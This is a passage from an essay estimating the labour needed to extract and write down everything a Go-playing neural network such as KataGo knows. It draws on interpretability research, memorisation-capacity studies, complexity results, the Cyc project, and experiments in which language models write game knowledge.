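For a Go network, one such claim might be that rotating the board never changes the probability of passing by more than a tenth. Du's four boards already disprove this for Leela Zero. If it were true of another network, a proof would cover every legal position, which no amount of testing could do. Nobody knows yet whether such proofs can be found for networks with millions of weights, and supporters present the idea as a hypothesis. Some claims would also be hard to state. "The network never treats a doomed group as safe" needs an exact definition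 of "doomed", and for most large groups on a full board nobody can calculate whether the group is doomed.

Another suggestion is to keep only the parts of a network's knowledge that people can understand. This might work for a model of how some part of the world behaves. It would not work for choosing moves in Go, where the rules fit on a page but the best play is far beyond anything people understand.

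Interpretability researchers also disagree about how much to attempt. In late 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues announced that they were moving away from near-complete reverse engineering because they found progress towards it disappointing. They now prefer to start from a specific safety problem, find a task on which they can measure success, and try the simplest method first. A probe that reliably detects one kind of bad behaviour is useful to them even if nobody can explain the rest of the network.

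Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older ambition soon afterwards. He argues mainly that two very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a developer who only observes behaviour may never learn which one a model has. He also expects real understanding to carry over to future models better than a method tuned to current ones. And he thinks progress is measurable, because researchers can check whether the circuits they find are getting smaller while still performing the network's task. His team trains language models in which most weights are zero, which makes the circuits easier to trace.

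Work on games supports Nanda on how much effort reverse-engineering takes and Gao on what understanding makes possible. Du stopped when a full circuit looked like too much work for what it would explain. Taufeeque's team continued and learned enough to make their network handle a much larger board, but they had only 96 channels to explain, while Du had 10,240 combinations of layer and channel.

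## What full extraction would cost

Du did not work out a full circuit even for ladders, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it would take to write down everything a Go network knows, which is a much larger job. A rough calculation can show what the total depends on. Several inputs are guesses, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### A formula for the labour

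Someone has to write each statement, check it against the network, and test whether it works alongside the others. This gives

*labour = n × (w + c) + m × t*

where *n* is the number of statements, *w* and *c* are the minutes needed to write and check one, *m* is the number of combinations tested and *t* is the minutes per test.

Suppose writing and checking a statement takes 10 minutes in total, and the team also tests each new statement against ten others, which takes one minute per pair.

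| Statements | Person-years to write and check | Person-years including ten tests each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 18.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 93 | 185 |

At these rates, Filan's 10 person-years would be enough for 108,000 statements without interaction tests, or 54,000 with them. The tests are hard to skip because rules that are each correct can still conflict, as Allis's did.

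Ten tests per statement would also cover only a very small share of the possible pairs. A list of 108,000 statements has about 5.8 billion pairs, and testing them all by hand would take 54,000 person-years. The team would need a computer to find the pairs that apply to the same positions and recommend different moves, and this search could still miss conflicts among three statements.

Ten minutes a statement may be far too little. If Fotland worked half time on The Many Faces of Go, he spent about 18 minutes on each of his 30,000 lines of code, or about 10 hours on each of his roughly 900 rules and patterns. The rules took so long because most of the code defined the terms they used. At 10 hours a statement, 10 person-years would produce only 1,800. The 10-minute figure therefore depends on somebody having already found suitable terms and written the code to recognise them.

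*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The formula covers writing and checking the descriptions but not finding parts worth describing. Finding them is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a network's built-in units do not reliably correspond to single concepts.

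When a description fails its test, researchers have to improve it or divide the network differently. If half of all attempts fail, each finished description takes two attempts on average, which doubles the work of writing and checking. Press and Golubev used language models to generate 800 proposals and ended up with 192 chess motifs, about four proposals per motif.

### How many statements a network could hold

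The number of statements matters even more than the time each one takes. One way to estimate it is to divide the information a network can store by the information in a typical statement:

*n ≈ P × b / s*

Here *P* is the number of weights, *b* is the usable bits per weight and *s* is the bits per statement. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

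*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) gives the number of weights in several KataGo networks. The 40-block network of Filan's time has 46,632,501.

Published figures for *b* come from language models. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers added strings until the total amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weight hold no usable information.

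Other studies found less. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used invented facts in a form like "USA, capital, Washington D.C." and found 2 bits per weight, even with weights rounded to 8 bits. In April 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* put the range in the literature at 2 to 4 bits. A month later, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used much the same method as Morris and colleagues and got only 0.78 to 0.83 bits, depending on how it fitted the line. The capacity of a weight evidently depends a good deal on the model's design and training.

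The size of a statement is my own kind of guesswork's weakest point in any such sum, but two comparisons narrow it down.

Shannon estimated from experiments in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter, so a 100-letter sentence holds roughly 100 bits. A Go pattern that specifies all 25 points of a 5 by 5 area and a recommended move inside it takes about 44 bits (25 × log₂3 + log₂25), and conditions such as "if this stone is alive" would add more. A range of 50 to 200 bits per sentence or pattern seems reasonable.

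| Bits per weight | 50 bits per statement | 100 bits per statement | 200 bits per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 750,000 | 370,000 | 190,000 |
| 2 | 1.9 million | 930,000 | 470,000 |
| 3.6 | 3.4 million | 1.7 million | 840,000 |

The middle entry, 930,000 statements, would take about 86 person-years at 10 minutes per statement. The lowest and highest entries would take 17 and 310 person-years. Even the lowest is above Filan's minimum.

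These counts are a rough ceiling. The capacity studies measured the most that a language model can hold, and a Go network may use much less of its capacity or fill some of it with chance detail. Networks also differ in how much playing strength they get from each weight. KataGo's page of extra networks describes a small network trained by a contributor called lionffen. Its size is between those of the old 6-block and 10-block networks, which have 1 million and 3 million weights, but it may compete with 15-block networks, which have nearly 10 million. That would cut the estimate by a factor of three to ten, though the small network may play poorly when it is behind or in unfamiliar positions, which full extraction also has to cover.

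Shrinking a network usually weakens it. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a chess network 13.2 times smaller than its teacher was 291 Elo points weaker when both used the same amount of search, so it would score about 16 percent against the teacher. A different student was 176 points weaker than its own teacher with 25 searches per move and 258 points weaker with 250. Because the gap grew with more search, a team could not count on search to make up for an incomplete list of statements.

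Hand-built networks show how little knowledge a weight can hold. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks whose weights come from written rules, not training. Its network for a chess endgame with a queen has 38.9 million weights, almost as many as KataGo's 40-block network. That is sixteen times as many as its network for a rook endgame on the same board, mainly because the queen network calculates the opponent's available moves exactly, while the rook network uses rules of thumb.

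The ceiling could also be too low, because people may not be able to state the knowledge as compactly as the network stores it. In Othello, for example, a list of local rules is far longer than the short loop it replaces. If a Go network has compact procedures that nobody recognises, a readable list of their results could be far longer than its weights.

Comparing the network with its training data is more encouraging. KataGo's public run has generated about 5.4 billion rows of training data. Even at one bit per row, that is 32 times what the 40-block network could store at 3.6 bits per weight. The network can't have memorised most of the data, so much of what it learned must apply to many positions. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on ordinary text, models likewise began to learn general patterns once the data exceeded their capacity.

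### What similar work has cost

Cyc is the best-known attempt to write down a large body of everyday knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and expected that it would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn more by reading. In a 2025 essay, Yuxi Liu put the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, which is 7 minutes and just under $7 per assertion. Heiko Paulheim's earlier figure, in *How much is a Triple?* (2018), was similar at $5.71.

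The 10-minute assumption therefore has a precedent, although Cyc's average includes many simple facts, some of them generated by software. Some of Cyc's assertions also conflicted, so its developers divided them into thousands of contexts. Each context was meant to be consistent, which spared the developers from reconciling every assertion with all the others.

Cycorp, the company that took over the project, sold systems based on Cyc, but Cyc never acquired the general common sense Lenat had hoped for. Its history shows that people can write tens of millions of statements if someone pays for 40 years of work, but also that the number of statements is a poor measure of progress. A Go team would at least have a better measure, because it could keep comparing its list with the network.

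Labels for a network's internal features take far less work to produce. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2, an older model, based on text that activated the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched the real activity. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 1 in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

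In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that its own method could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with an open model, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, about a tenth of a cent and half a cent per label, 930,000 labels would cost between $800 and $5,300. Paying people $100,000 a year to write them would cost $8.6 million.

The low price covers only labels, and a label such as "groups with few liberties" names a concept without stating what the network concludes from it. A label can also score well and still be wrong. Jing Huang and colleagues examined OpenAI's explanations of neurons in 2023 and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied.

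Tracing how a network reaches one answer takes much more work. In 2025, Anthropic published a method that replaces parts of a language model with more interpretable features and draws a graph of how they affect one another. Its researchers said that understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

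If "a few hours" means three, and failures take as long as successes, each explained prompt takes 12 hours of work. Ten person-years would then explain 1,500 prompts. If a Go position took as much work as a short prompt, that would cover every move of ten 150-move games. At this rate, a team could make progress only if explaining one position also explained many others, as Du's channel 118 does for ladders in one direction.

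### Why the shortest list may be out of reach

A team would like the shortest list of if-then rules that reproduces the network. Mostefa Golea proved in 1996 that finding such a list for a trained network is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most researchers believe that none exists.

Explaining a single decision can be hard too. Pablo Barceló and colleagues (2020) studied the smallest set of input facts that guarantees a network's output, whatever the other facts are. For a Go move, that is the smallest set of points whose contents make the network choose the move, regardless of the rest of the board. For networks with several layers, even checking that a proposed set guarantees the output is hard in the worst case, and finding the smallest set is believed to be harder still.

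To check a set by brute force, a computer has to fill the remaining points in every possible way. If the set leaves 30 points open, there are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, ways to fill them, before discarding illegal positions. At 1,000 positions a second, this would take about 6,500 years. A full-size board has about 5 × 10¹⁰⁸ possible sets of points.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham similarly showed in 2024 that many versions of the search for a smallest circuit are intractable, and that several remain so when researchers accept an approximate answer or limit the circuit's size.

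If the usual conjectures are true, these results rule out a fast method guaranteed to find the shortest description of every network. They imply much less about KataGo's 40-block network, because they describe how the worst-case work grows across a whole family of networks, including ones nobody would train, and KataGo's is a single network of fixed size. It may also have regularities that make a short description easier to find, like the repeated weights in the Sokoban network.

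A useful list doesn't have to be the shortest either. A list twice as long as necessary takes twice as much work to write, but that is a much smaller problem than a single check that takes 6,500 years. Adolfi and colleagues also found that some looser kinds of circuit, in which only certain parts have to be indispensable, are easy to find. People would normally accept a rule that holds in nearly all realistic positions, which they can test by sampling.

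The results weaken any claim that a list of statements is complete and no longer than it needs to be. A team with 900,000 statements would have no practical way to rule out a better list of 10,000 that worked as well. It also generally couldn't prove that its own list agrees with the network on every legal board.

### Keeping the list up to date

The best program changes while people are describing it. The blog of Jane Street, a trading firm, describes an early example, an attempt to teach KataGo a single problem. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is often considered the deepest Go problem ever composed. People have spent many person-years on it and published books about it without settling the answer.

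KataGo's existing network missed many of the problem's key ideas, so its developers trained it for a week on 28 graphics processors, starting about 70 percent of its practice games from positions in the problem. During training, KataGo's preferred line kept moving between known variations. It found one of the strangest moves in the accepted solution only in the last few days.

By the end, KataGo also preferred three new moves. The best human line had given Black a win by 3 points, but KataGo now favoured White by 1 or 2. People who began studying the new moves found some support for them, but the answer remained uncertain. In some variations, KataGo still needed tens of thousands of tries to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

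If three teams had described KataGo's evaluation of this problem, one at the start of the week, one in the middle and one at the end, their descriptions could have disagreed and all been accurate. The training concentrated on one position, though, so its evaluations probably changed much faster than they do in an ordinary run.

Most of what an established program has learned seems more stable. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* reports that the great majority of opening lines the books had rated as draws were still rated as draws in the 2026 edition. Many inferior moves became more clearly inferior, and a smaller number of evaluations changed a lot.

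The programs change quickly. KataGo's public run has produced a new network every two or three days on average since November 2020, and volunteers contributed over 400,000 training games in one week of autumn 2026. The chess program Stockfish got a new network design in version 18, with a reported gain of up to 46 Elo points, and another in version 19, with a gain of up to 44 more.

Suppose that writing the whole list costs *C* person-years, that a team supplies *T* person-years of work a year, and that a share *r* of the finished statements goes out of date each year. The list stops growing when replacing old statements takes all the team's time, which happens when the finished share reaches

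*T / (r × C)*

With ten people, 86 person-years of work and a fifth of the statements expiring each year, this comes to 10 / (0.2 × 86), or 58 percent, so the team would never finish. If only a tenth expired each year, the team would eventually complete the list but then need almost nine of its ten people to maintain it. Nobody has measured *r* for a Go network. A team that settled for Filan's silver medal could avoid the problem by choosing one network and ignoring its successors.

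### What language models could take over

Language models can already do much of the writing. In Press and Golubev's study, each of the 800 proposals could use up to 65,536 tokens (pieces of text), including reasoning, so the 192 motifs took at most 52 million tokens. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the output cost at most about $7 per motif. This is close to Cyc's price per assertion and slightly less than the $9 that ten minutes of a person's time would cost at $100,000 a year.

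Finding each new motif would probably take more work as the list grew, because it has to differ from the ones already there. Even when the list was still tiny, the study's program rejected 34 of Qwen3.5's 100 proposals because they overlapped too much with earlier motifs. It rejected 55 of GPT-5.6 Sol's proposals because they barely separated winning positions from losing ones.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a more surprising experiment, in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, had to set the 1.48 million weights of a 9 by 9 Go network, all of which started at zero. Claude could write code containing Go logic to calculate the weights, but it could not train the network or simulate games. In one version of the task, it also could not run the network. The network it produced in that version won 94 and 88 percent of its games against two small trained networks, and 85 percent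 against a trained network of its own size.

This is close to the revival of GOFAI that Ngo described, except that a language model did the programming. It suggests that writing down elementary Go knowledge now takes very little human labour. However, the opponents were weak. The one of equal size had trained on 710,000 games, while its counterpart in the original study, which this experiment replicated, had trained on 20 million. The experiment also ran each version only once, and Claude used its existing knowledge of Go rather than knowledge extracted from a strong network.

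Computers can do much of the checking as well. Testing each of 930,000 statements on 10,000 positions would take 9.3 billion evaluations. If one graphics processor evaluates 1,000 positions a second and costs $2 an hour, this would take about 2,600 hours and cost about $5,200. Testing search too, by giving KataGo 100 visits per position, would raise the cost to about $520,000. Both prices are guesses, but they are small compared with the cost of 86 person-years of labour.

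Automatic checks have trouble with situations that nobody thought to sample. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes one attacker trained for 409 days of processor time to find positions that a Go-playing transformer misjudged. At an assumed $1 an hour, training that one attacker against one network would have cost nearly $10,000, and finding no weakness would not have proved that none existed.

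People also have to decide whether a statement is understandable and whether it means what its name suggests. Experts may disagree, as the chess masters who judged BinProp's explanations often did. Choosing among statements that look correct is another problem. When Press and Golubev used the test answers to pick the best motif from all eight models' selections, the average chess score was 0.660, compared with 0.296 for the best model's ordinary selection. The models had often found a better motif than the one a user would have received, but identifying it required answers the user would not normally have.

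Checking a random 1 percent of 930,000 statements at 10 minutes each would take less than one person-year. If the checkers found no errors, they could be 95 percent confident that the whole list contained fewer than about 300 errors. But the check would not detect knowledge that the language models left off the list.

### The price of each target

The easiest target already exists in a limited form, since KataGo gives its preferred move and expected score for any position. Extracting reasons takes more work, and the figure below uses the guess of 12 hours from circuit tracing in language models. The ranges for the archive assume 10 minutes per statement and use the lowest and highest estimates of the number of statements.

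A hand-written program also needs the interaction tests and code to recognise every term, and there is no good estimate for that code. Someone who wanted to know everything personally would have to study the archive after others had written it. At a minute per statement, Nisan's one-year course would cover 108,000 statements, about an eighth of the middle estimate. Reading the rest once would take nearly eight more years, and the reader would still have to remember it all and recognise when each statement applied.

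| Target | Estimated cost | Status of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand answers: moves and scores | No extra labour | Known: KataGo already provides them |
| On-demand answers: traced reasons | About 12 hours per explained position | Guess, based on language models |
| Readable archive, written and checked by people | 17 to 310 person-years | Calculated from guessed inputs |
| Readable archive, written by language models, with people checking 1 percent | 0.2 to 3 person-years of checking, plus computing and the work of finding terms | Guess: nobody has shown that models can write a complete one |
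| Hand-written program that plays like the original | At least 35 to 620 person-years, plus code for the terms | Guess: possibly unachievable |
| One person knowing everything | The cost of the archive, plus 2 to 31 years of reading | Guess: probably unachievable |
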